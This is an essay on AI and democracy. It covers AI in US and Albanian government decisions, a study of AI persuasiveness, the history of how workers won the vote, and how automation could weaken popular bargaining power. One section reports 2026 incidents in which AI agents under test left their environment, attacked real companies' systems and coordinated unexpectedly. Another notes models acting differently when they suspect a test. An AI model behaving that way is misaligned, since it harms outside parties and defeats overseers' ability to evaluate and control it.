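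The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office of the Trump administration, offered the housing department a tool for removing rules. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes how it would label each housing regulation "keep", "delete" or "partial delete". Lawyers would then review the labels, and staff would decide. The instructions made elimination the default and asked anyone who disagreed to give a written reason. Busy officials usually leave defaults alone, so whoever set this one had already made much of the decision. It is unclear whether the department has changed any rule because of the tool.

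American agencies have to explain their rules, and courts can strike down a rule if the explanation is inadequate. Former federal officials warn that this could happen to rules made with AI (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). Congressional staff now draft bills with chatbots, but the lawyers who check the bills say that correcting one takes longer than drafting it (Stan, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, 2026).

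### Decisions handed to AI

In September 2025 Albania appointed an AI avatar called Diella as a minister. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama promised to make public tenders "100% free of corruption". A year later, Diella's part in awarding contracts was still unclear. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), the head of the procurement agency said officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

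Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, although nobody has found evidence that the Diella platform was involved. The government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that people will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. Albania has therefore announced more delegation of power to AI than it has carried out.

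In 2025, two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, without announcing it, and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to be inclusive and a study of how the plastics industry influenced cities. DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

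In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had tried to distance itself from the chatbot's answers, but the court held that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Its written exchange with the chatbot also gave the court unusually clear evidence of discrimination, whereas an official who sorted the grants by hand could have kept the reasons private.

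Some officials want to remove people from routine decisions. Ankur Saini, a technology officer at the US Transportation Department, told a conference that his agency oversees about 7 million commercial drivers but handles about 500,000 inspections a year. He thinks AI agents will have to take over low-risk steps such as requesting documents, because otherwise staffing will always limit the number of checks. Officials at the energy department and the agency that runs Medicare disagreed at the same event, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*. Saini's argument is reasonable for paperwork, but it would also apply to any other task with more cases than staff, including sorting grants.

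### How persuasive AI is

AI could also affect politics by changing what people think. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, published their plans before collecting the data.

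In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The other party was either an AI model or a person, and participants were not told which. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the change with that of participants who had chatted to an AI about something non-political. The figures are points on the 100-point scale:

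| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed their gap with the AI from 6.0 points to 4.1 in matched comparisons, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the people in these experiments was clearly better than the AI.

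The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when the other party was making things up.

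The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that could be due to chance. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect. Participants were also paid to read a stranger's messages, and few voters spend 14 minutes doing that. The experiments show that AI can persuade people under favourable conditions, but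 not how many votes it could change.

Unlike these participants, an official writing a regulation has months to check claims and colleagues to help him, but the volume of claims could still be a problem. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which limited what broadband companies could do with Internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that the broadband industry had funded a campaign responsible for 8.5 million of them. Most of the fake comments were crude copies of a few texts. AI could word each one differently, so officials could not discard them as duplicates.

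### Agents that acted without authorisation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, attacked real companies' systems, and worked together in ways OpenAI had not expected. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. METR, which investigated one of the OpenAI attacks, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them.

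Nobody has reported that these agents tried to influence a law or an official. The incidents matter to politics because lawmakers usually write rules on the assumption that a company decides what its technology does. A factory inspector who fined a mill owner could expect the owner to stop the machine. A fine has less effect on a company that did not intend its AI's behaviour and does not know how to prevent it.

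### Regulating by trial and error

The historical lesson most at risk is that governments can regulate badly at first and improve. Britain's factory laws improved because their failures became visible and Parliament could correct them. This required that what inspectors saw was a fair guide to what happened when they were away, and that the thing being regulated could not obstruct the correction.

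The case for a break with the past is that AI could remove both conditions. A loom ran the same way whether or not an inspector was watching, but some AI models behave differently when their situation looks like a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, a good test result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. AI can also write comments to regulators, draft an amendment that weakens a rule and argue for the amendment with individual voters.

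Inspectors have faced deception before. Mill owners and parents lied about children's ages after the 1833 Act, and the problem eased after Britain began registering births in 1837. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. University researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Regulators recovered by changing the test, but the deception had gone on for six years, even though engineers had written the software and investigators could find it. In an AI model, the same behaviour could arise during training without anybody having written it, and nobody could find it by reading the code.

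### The corporation as an earlier artificial agent

The hardest objection to this argument is that people began building powerful artificial agents centuries ago, in the form of states and corporations, as the political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023). These can own property, make decisions that no single member would make, and outlive everyone who works for them. He thinks that in this sense the arrival of machines that act for themselves, which technologists expect in the future, has already happened once. Thomas Hobbes described the state as "an artificial man" in 1651, as AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes, though he also knew that it depended on the people in it.

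If Runciman is right, earlier governments already regulated some things that could write, persuade and respond. Corporations, which industrialisation made far larger, have done all three. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line US House bill on bank regulation. Tobacco companies spent more than four decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

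Governments learned to regulate corporations by trial and error, but slowly. Congress created a commission to regulate American railways in 1887. The railways challenged it in court, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. Congress granted that power in 1906, nineteen years after the first law. Even this success is disputed, because some historians think the railways had wanted federal regulation all along to protect themselves from competition.

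The corporation is therefore a counterexample to the simple version of the argument, but a narrower version still holds because a corporation can act only through people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or testify, as the former tobacco executive Jeffrey Wigand did in the 1990s, and directors can go to prison. A corporation also drafts and argues only as fast as its staff can work, so until now it has moved at roughly the same pace as the officials who regulate it.

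A company whose AI systems did the research, legal drafting and public relations would lose much of this restraint, since few employees would know enough to testify. This has hardly happened yet. Under slow diffusion or in the compressed decade, companies would still employ many people, and the history of corporate regulation would be a fairly good guide, including to how long correction takes. Under general automation, the human check would be mostly gone. Runciman's comparison also suggests a worse possibility, that corporations become stronger because they own the AI. They could then lobby with as many arguments as they wanted to produce.

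### Tool or agent

Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as normal technology, reject much of this picture. In passages quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters rather than intelligence. In their view, people who use AI gain power too, and AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people working with its help. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems.

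Cases of delegation so far mostly support them. An Albanian digital expert told ABC Color that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and name. In the humanities case, people chose the tool and the question, and the court treated those people as the decision-makers.

In their original 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, particularly if the trained people worked in teams and had simple software. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear advantage for AI, but their test did not quite match the prediction. The sacrifice was only a few pence, which is barely against anyone's interest, and the human persuaders worked alone and could not paste in prepared text. The result weakens the prediction, but it could still be right about larger sacrifices.

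The blogger oliviahelens objects to comparing AI with people who use AI. If the unit is always a person with AI, every improvement in AI counts as a human gain by definition, so the comparison is little evidence of who is in control. Her example is chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat a computer alone, but she says the person has contributed nothing since around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess and attribute it to speed. They think that in many other fields chance limits what anyone can achieve, and that people are already close to that limit. But speed turned out to matter in persuasion, where the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters once it had to write at their pace.

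The 2026 incidents are evidence against the idea that companies can already control their AI systems, since the companies involved employ some of the world's leading specialists in AI safety. The incidents are weaker evidence that control requires a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to ordinary measures, such as giving a system only the access it needs and monitoring what it does, and better use of these might have prevented the attacks. A series of similar incidents after companies had thoroughly adopted such measures would be strong evidence against their view.

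Governments may be able to regulate AI without settling whether it is really an agent. Lawyers argued for generations about whether a corporation is a real person or a legal fiction, while governments taxed corporations, sued them and limited their employees' working hours.

### What AI could do for regulators and citizens

AI could also make it easier to regulate AI. The US Transportation Department says AI helps it digest the tens of thousands of comments it receives on complex rules (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). DOGE claimed in a presentation to the housing department that its tool could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours instead of 36, though a former labour department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions behind this were badly wrong. Governments short of technical staff would gain the most from such tools. Kazakhstan's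 platform also checks draft laws for corruption risks and conflicts of interest, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. A newspaper or a small campaign group could use similar software to check a government.

The law professor Mauro Zamboni has proposed a way to decide where such help is appropriate. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), he separates acquiring, organising and comparing knowledge from legislative judgement, which belongs to people with democratic authority. Under this division, AI could summarise comments, but those people would decide whose objections matter. The two kinds of work are easily confused, as when the housing tool presented a recommendation to delete a rule as an analysis of it.

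Citizens might gain from persuasive AI as well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. People might also become better informed, since AI persuades mainly by making factual claims, but that depends on whether the claims are true. In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

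The same researchers warn that even equal access would leave power with the companies that make the models, because these companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. Railways had no closely comparable power. They hired lawyers and befriended members of Parliament, but they did not supply the clerks who drafted railway laws or the lawyers who represented farmers in complaints about freight rates. A ministry that uses a commercial model to analyse a law on AI depends on a company with an interest in the result. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it accepts a model some months behind the best.

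## How far past political concessions depended on mass labour and armies

Before 1867 few British mill workers could vote and none drafted the laws that governed their mills, but they could still make trouble for lawmakers. Many writers who worry about AI think such pressure produced much of modern democracy, so democracy might weaken if governments and employers no longer needed ordinary people. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on whether these writers are right about the past.

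### What governments and employers needed from ordinary people

Factories, mines and railways brought workers together, so a strike could stop much of a country's production or turn into a revolt. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike for the vote. Within a week parliament gave the vote to all men aged 25 and over, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Finland adopted universal suffrage for men and women in 1906, after a general strike the previous autumn.

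States also came to need mass armies. *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel's (2026) review of the research, describes the vote as the most credible reward leaders could offer men they asked to risk their lives. Campaigners in Sweden, which introduced general conscription in 1901, demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle".

Wars and growing states cost money, and people who paid more tax could ask for a say in return. Rulers had made such bargains long before industrialisation. Medieval English kings called parliaments largely to get consent to taxes.

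Employers in the late nineteenth century increasingly needed workers who could read instructions and keep records. This made free schooling more attractive to people with power, and educated workers were harder to replace.

Each explanation implies a different timing for political concessions. They should follow riots and strikes if elites feared revolt, cluster around wars if governments needed soldiers, coincide with new taxes if governments needed money, and coincide with the growth of skilled industry if employers needed schools.

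### Why an elite would share power

Instead of extending the vote, a frightened elite could hand out money until the danger passed and keep control of the government. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) explained why this might fail in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the paper among their theoretical work on institutions when it awarded them and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize.

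In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority, and each period goes as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are able to revolt. The probability is q in every period, whatever happened in the one before.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it does not, it chooses a tax and shares the proceeds equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the elite with nothing.
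4. If the elite has extended the vote, the poor set the tax in this period and every later one.

The elite cannot commit itself to sharing money in the future. It will share while a revolution is possible, but it has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because it lets them set taxes even when there is no threat of revolution.

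An example with invented numbers shows when the elite gives in. Suppose that the poor are 80 percent of the population and earn 50 a year each, while the rich earn 300. No tax can exceed 40 percent, because people would then move their work out of the taxed economy. A revolution destroys 52 percent of the economy, and the poor divide the rest. Yearly incomes are then:

| Situation | Poor person | Rich person |
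|---|---|---|
| Elite rules, no transfers | 50 | 300 |
| Elite rules, highest possible transfers | 70 | 220 |
| Democracy | 70 | 220 |
| After a revolution | 60 | 0 |

Suppose also that people value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, so that the present year carries a tenth of the weight and the whole future carries nine-tenths. A poor person who accepts transfers gets 70 this year. In later years she gets 70 when a revolution is possible and 50 when it is not, which averages 50 + 20q. The offer is therefore worth this much a year:

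0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (50 + 20q) = 52 + 18q

A revolution is worth 60 to the poor. The elite can prevent one with transfers alone, and so keep power, only if q, the share of years in which the poor are dangerous, is above about 0.44. Acemoglu and Robinson call this threshold q*. If the poor are dangerous less often, the promise of transfers is worth too little to them, and the elite extends the vote to avoid losing everything. The threshold is higher in more unequal societies, where a revolution offers the poor more.

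The model implies, surprisingly, that a poor majority that is always well organised is less likely to get the vote than one that is dangerous only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century. Otto von Bismarck's government responded with social insurance, and the parliament that German men elected could not appoint ministers until the end of the First World War. But nobody can measure q, the probability that the poor pose a threat at a given time, for nineteenth-century Germany or Britain, so the model can fit both a country that conceded the vote and one that did not.

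The original result also has a gap. Suppose q is 0.4 and the poor expect the elite to extend the vote the next time they are dangerous. One year of transfers followed by a wait is worth about 68 a year to them, which is better than a revolution, so the elite can postpone extending the vote. In the example, the elite is sure to extend it at the first threat only if q is below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.44, the elite may hold out for a while, at some risk of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction under the same title. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, treats the vote as something an elite can extend gradually, as Britain's elite did.

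Two omissions matter more for the question of labour. The elite in the model cannot use force, although real elites often did, and the model has no strikes. The poor have power because they can seize the economy, and the elite's need for their work plays no direct part. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest only that organisation and crowded cities make dangerous moments more frequent.

### Whether fear of revolt brought the vote

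Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 Reform Act, said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson cite this in support of their model. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence.

The timing of Britain's next reform is better evidence than anything Grey said. Lord John Russell repeatedly proposed extending the vote in the calm 1850s, but MPs saw no need for it. After a recession and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed an act in 1867 that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. This is only one country, though, so the timing could be a coincidence.

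Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, reasoning that news of one would alarm a government whether or not it was already planning reform. For example, the Danish king offered to extend the vote in March 1848, as revolutions spread across Central Europe.

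Aidt and Jensen found that, in 12 Western European countries, one additional revolution elsewhere was associated with an electorate about two percentage points larger, as a share of men of voting age. It also raised the odds that a country would pass a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent. If the chance was 4 percent in an ordinary year, it would rise to about 7 percent. The effect on the timing of reform was smaller, but still present, in a broader sample of up to 21 countries. Their estimate of the long-run effect on the size of the electorate is about 30 points, but in a model like theirs, that is the effect of one additional revolution every year. The effect of a single revolution fades.

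Countries with revolutionary neighbours might have been about to reform anyway. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the link between nearby revolutions and reform. A harder problem is that revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, and either could have led to reform. The link survived when Aidt and Jensen allowed for shocks common to all countries in each year, though in one version it was only weakly statistically significant. It was also stronger closer to the revolution, which fits fear, but liberal ideas probably spread more easily to neighbours too.

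Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the British case more directly in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots of autumn 1830, farm labourers in southern England burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the results of the 1831 election, which was largely about reform. Reform supporters did better where there had been more riots nearby. The previous House of Commons had approved the reform bill in principle by a single vote, so the election mattered a great deal.

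The Swing rioters had very little power as workers, because the machines they smashed were replacing hand threshing, their main winter job. Their fires still frightened voters, which suggests that people can put pressure on a government without having work to withhold. The rioters gained nothing directly, since the 1832 Reform Act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, and many farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

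Governments also needed people to put down revolts, and they could not be sure those people would obey. In February 1848 the Paris National Guard, a citizen militia, sided with the protesters, and the king fled. That June, the army crushed a workers' rising in the same city. In Petrograd in 1917, strikes became a revolution when soldiers, most of them conscripts from ordinary families, refused to fire on the crowds and joined them.

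Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove democratisation, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. He cites Libya, which had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet its rebels needed NATO's air force to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership is a poor test of the nineteenth-century argument, because the crowds of 1848 succeeded where soldiers or militiamen changed sides, and private guns mattered less. Von Knebel also leaves out Aidt and Jensen's study, which is the most direct evidence on whether fear of revolt drove democratisation.

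### Soldiers, taxes and schools

In Europe, most laws on universal suffrage passed around major wars. Britain's 1918 act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because the old rules required a year's residence at one address and would have excluded many returning soldiers. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war increased the electorate by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the short run, more than a revolution abroad did, but it had no clear effect on when countries passed major reforms.

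Defeat also caused revolutions, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. German soldiers and sailors mutinied in 1918, and the democratic constitution followed within a year. Sweden is a useful comparison because it stayed neutral. Its conservatives gave way in late 1918 during an economic crisis and mass protests, soon after the revolutions in Russia and Germany, so they seem to have feared revolt. Conscription alone was not enough, since Prussia introduced it for all men in 1814 and Russia in 1874, decades before either had an elected national parliament.

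*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, examines thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to explain why states needed so many soldiers. Armies grew once railways could move and supply them, as in 1870, when Prussia and its allies sent more than 400,000 men to the French border in under three weeks. Armies shrank in the late twentieth century, when states could deliver explosives precisely from a distance. Von Knebel cites the study for the claim that leaders raised large armies more easily when they extended political rights, but the study measures army size and does not test how it affected voting rights.

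Mass armies may have won ordinary people other concessions. In other work, Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments taxed the rich heavily during the world wars because they were conscripting everyone else. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

The evidence that broad taxation brought the vote is weaker, because much of that taxation came afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson report that British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, after three extensions of the vote. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, long after most of them had gained the vote. Taxation did sometimes influence who could vote, as when Britain's 1867 Reform Act enfranchised male householders in towns who paid local property taxes. But paying taxes was not enough, since poor people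 had paid duties on tea, sugar and beer for generations without a vote.

The argument that schooling led to the vote has a similar problem with timing. Britain committed to providing elementary schools everywhere in 1870, three years after many town workers got the vote. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent that year to 100 percent in 1900. The timing fits better with the idea that voters demanded schools. Prussia had most of its children in school by the middle of the 19th century and was still far from democratic. Von Knebel adds that employers had little reason to push for schooling, since the benefits took decades to arrive and went mostly to other firms. Aidt and Jensen found that education had little consistent effect on the vote.

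### Elites with their own reasons

An elite might also share power because some of its members expected to gain. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) propose an explanation of this kind for Britain that doesn't depend on a threat of revolution. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving jobs and favours to small groups. As the electorate grows, this becomes too expensive, and politicians have to offer things that everyone uses, such as sewers and clean water. Many members of the elite received few favours and lived in the same unhealthy cities as everyone else, so they could be better off with more voters.

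Lizzeri and Persico's explanation is plausible for Victorian cities, which spent heavily on water and sanitation after the reforms. Aidt and Jensen used the share of people living in towns as a measure of the demand for such services, and it mostly had no significant effect on extensions of the vote, but the measure is too rough to settle the matter. The explanation also leaves room for popular need, because the growth of industrial cities made sewers urgent.

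Party rivalry is another possible motive. In 1866 the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a modest Liberal reform bill, and the following year he passed a more radical one himself. He may have hoped that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties regarded reform as inevitable and fought over its terms. This seems right about Disraeli, though the defeat doesn't rule out that he was trying to win votes.

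Some sparsely populated American states gave the vote to nearly all white men early in the nineteenth century, without much threat of revolution. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff argue that these states wanted to attract settlers. Labour was scarce and land was worth little without it, so families also had bargaining power because they could choose another state.

Of the explanations for why elites extended the vote, ideas are the hardest to test. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Rousseau and Paine had readers across Europe in the early nineteenth century, so their ideas cannot explain why Sweden and Germany democratised so much later than France. But they accept that changing values were the main reason British women got the vote in 1918 and 1928. Militant campaigners bombed buildings and cut telegraph lines, but they never threatened a revolution. Acemoglu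 and Robinson add that women's votes had little effect on redistribution, so the elite had less to fear from them.

Supporters of the labour explanation can point out that British women gained the vote after four years of making munitions, but French women did the same work and did not get the vote until 1944. The threat of revolution therefore explains little about how women, half of the adult population, gained the vote.

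### Landowners who no longer needed workers

Farm machinery poses a problem for the view that democracy rests on the elite's need for labour. It is well established that large landowners have usually opposed democracy. In *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020), the political scientists David Samuels and Henry Thomson argue that they did so because they needed many cheap workers, and a government that denied those workers rights helped to keep wages low and stopped people from leaving. Once tractors and harvesters did the work, landowners had much less reason to oppose democracy.

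Farm work could be mechanized very quickly. In 1960 machines picked 42 percent of the cotton in the American South, and by the end of the decade they picked nearly all of it. California's tomato growers had 25 mechanical harvesters in 1961 and 1,000 six years later. White landowners in the South had resisted voting rights and schooling for Black workers for generations. Samuels and Thomson argue that mechanization made this opposition less fierce, which made reform easier for others to win. They do not claim that it turned the landowners into supporters of civil rights.

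Samuels and Thomson tested the idea by comparing tractors per hectare with ratings of democracy across many countries, mostly between 1960 and 2000. An increase of one standard deviation in tractors, a typical difference between countries and years, went with a gain of about 16 points on a 100-point scale of democracy. Adjusting for income and for democracy in neighbouring countries reduced the effect by about 40 percent. Adjusting for worldwide changes in each year as well reduced it to about 8 points, and it was then no longer statistically significant on two other measures of democracy. They call the evidence preliminary and correlational. Tractors spread along with much else that might favour democracy, such as growing cities.

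The mechanism is convincing even if the size of its effect is uncertain, because history has many examples of elites who needed labour and used force to get it. Caribbean sugar planters depended on mass labour, and they enslaved their workers. Landowners in early modern Poland and Prussia seeking to export more grain tied peasants more tightly to their estates. An elite's need for workers helps those workers only if they can withhold their labour; otherwise it gives the elite a reason to control them.

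Labour shortages could also change landowners' minds about reform. In parts of Germany where industry drew workers away before 1914, some landowners began to support electoral reform because controlling the remaining workers had become too expensive. So workers seem to have been worst off politically where landowners needed them and could easily keep them from leaving.

But mechanisation did little for the farm workers. In Malaysia, machines harvested no rice in 1970 and more than 80 percent of it by 1980. Landowners then stopped providing a midday meal and an end-of-harvest feast, and some forced tenants off the land. The workers had lost their bargaining power with landowners, whatever happened to their right to vote.

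Many displaced farm workers, in Malaysia and elsewhere, could move to cities where other employers needed them. Black families who left the South could vote in Chicago and Detroit, which gave politicians from those cities reason to support civil rights in Washington. The tractor evidence comes from cases where one group of employers stopped needing workers while others still did, so it is a much weaker guide to an economy in which hardly any employer needs them.

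### How much popular bargaining power explains

Pressure from below is the best explanation of when poorer men in Europe got the vote between about 1830 and 1920, and Aidt and Jensen provide the strongest evidence for it. Even their estimates leave most of the differences between countries' paths to local history. Pressure from below explains women's suffrage and voting rights on the American frontier much less well. No study measures how much each cause contributed to democracy.

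It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from labour. Strictly, popular bargaining power means withholding work, taxes or military service, which excludes rioting. Strikes clearly mattered in Belgium and Finland. But Aidt and Jensen note that the link Wonik Kim reported in 2007 between strikes and suffrage reform in 12 countries is not robust to controlling for lasting differences between countries or for changes over time that affected all of them. The evidence for military service is stronger, and comes from both the reforms around the world wars and the soldiers who refused to fire. Work may have mattered most indirectly, by bringing people together in cities and giving them unions and parties through which to organise.

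All of this concerns how people got the vote, and keeping it may depend on other things. Elites have sometimes taken the vote back, though Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they cannot. In 1850, two years after its revolution, France took the vote from 2.8 million men. From 1890, southern American states disenfranchised most Black men even though white landowners still depended on their labour.

Other democracies have lost some of the original sources of pressure without losing the vote. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and the share of American workers in unions has fallen from about a third in the 1950s to about a tenth. Courts, parties and the habit of voting may now help preserve the vote, as fear once did. Neither change severely tests whether the vote can survive without the original pressure, because the country still needed almost everybody's work and taxes.

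## What automating that labour would do to popular bargaining power

Nobody has yet governed a modern country that could do without most of its people. Several researchers think general automation would create such countries, and that ordinary citizens would then lose much of the power their ancestors won. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
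2. Most income then goes to the owners of AI systems, chips, power stations and land, and governments collect most of their revenue from those owners instead of from workers.
3. Governments can police, fight and administer with far fewer people.
4. Rulers and owners therefore lose most of their reasons to share power with ordinary people or spend money on them.
5. Over time, they stop doing so.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on money and compare the future they fear to countries that depend on oil revenue. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add the automation of government. They argue that this could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or state would replace people with AI to keep up with its competitors. Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. In *The Political-Economic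 Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats this outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but worth attention because it would be so bad.

### Machines that can do the new jobs too

General automation would break the familiar pattern of new jobs replacing lost ones, because machines would take the new jobs as well. Carvalho compares this to running out of rungs on a ladder. People displaced by industrial machines could move up to work that needed intelligence, but AI competes with them for that work.

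Drago and Laine imagine a large company that bought laptops for its staff in the 2000s. The laptops made analysts more productive but could not do the analysis without them. In 2030 the same company tries an AI system that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the analyst costs. Drago and Laine expect such companies to stop hiring juniors first, then lay them off, and later replace managers. They accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this down. They also think robots are further away than AI that can do office work. If they are right about robots, electricians would keep their bargaining power longer than accountants.

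General automation could leave most people employed but with almost no power to bargain by withholding their work. If a machine could do any job for $2 an hour, employers would pay a person little more than that, except where customers want a human. If workers went on strike, their employer could replace them with machines for about the same price.

Rising wages might make workers feel most secure shortly before they lose their bargaining power. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise at first, because people become more valuable in the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Wages then collapse before the last of those tasks is automated.

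### What a general strike would cost

The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* applies the argument to strikes, which lose their force if a country can produce almost as much without human labour. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that everybody stops work, that the machines keep running but cannot take over the strikers' tasks, and that the government gives in once the country has lost a tenth of a year's output.

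| Share of output people produce | Cost of a one-month strike, as a share of a year's output | Time until the government gives in |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.7% | 46 days |
| 40% | 3.3% | 91 days |
| 8% | 0.7% | 456 days |

If the strikers have enough savings for 60 days, they win in the first case and lose in the other two. Halving the share of output that people produce therefore more than halves their power, because it turns a strike that would have succeeded into one that fails.

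Workers could lose bargaining power without becoming less productive. If people produce as much as before while machines make the whole economy ten times larger, output that was 80 percent of the old economy is only 8 percent of the new one. A strike would withhold the same quantity of goods as before, but the country could now live without those goods.

This arithmetic wrongly treats human and machine output as separate. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, but output would fall by far more than 60 percent if every American stopped work tomorrow, because most machines need somebody to run them. A small group of workers can matter a great deal for the same reason. Coal miners were about 1 percent of the British workforce in the winter of 1973–74, when their dispute with the government led it to restrict most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime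 minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost.

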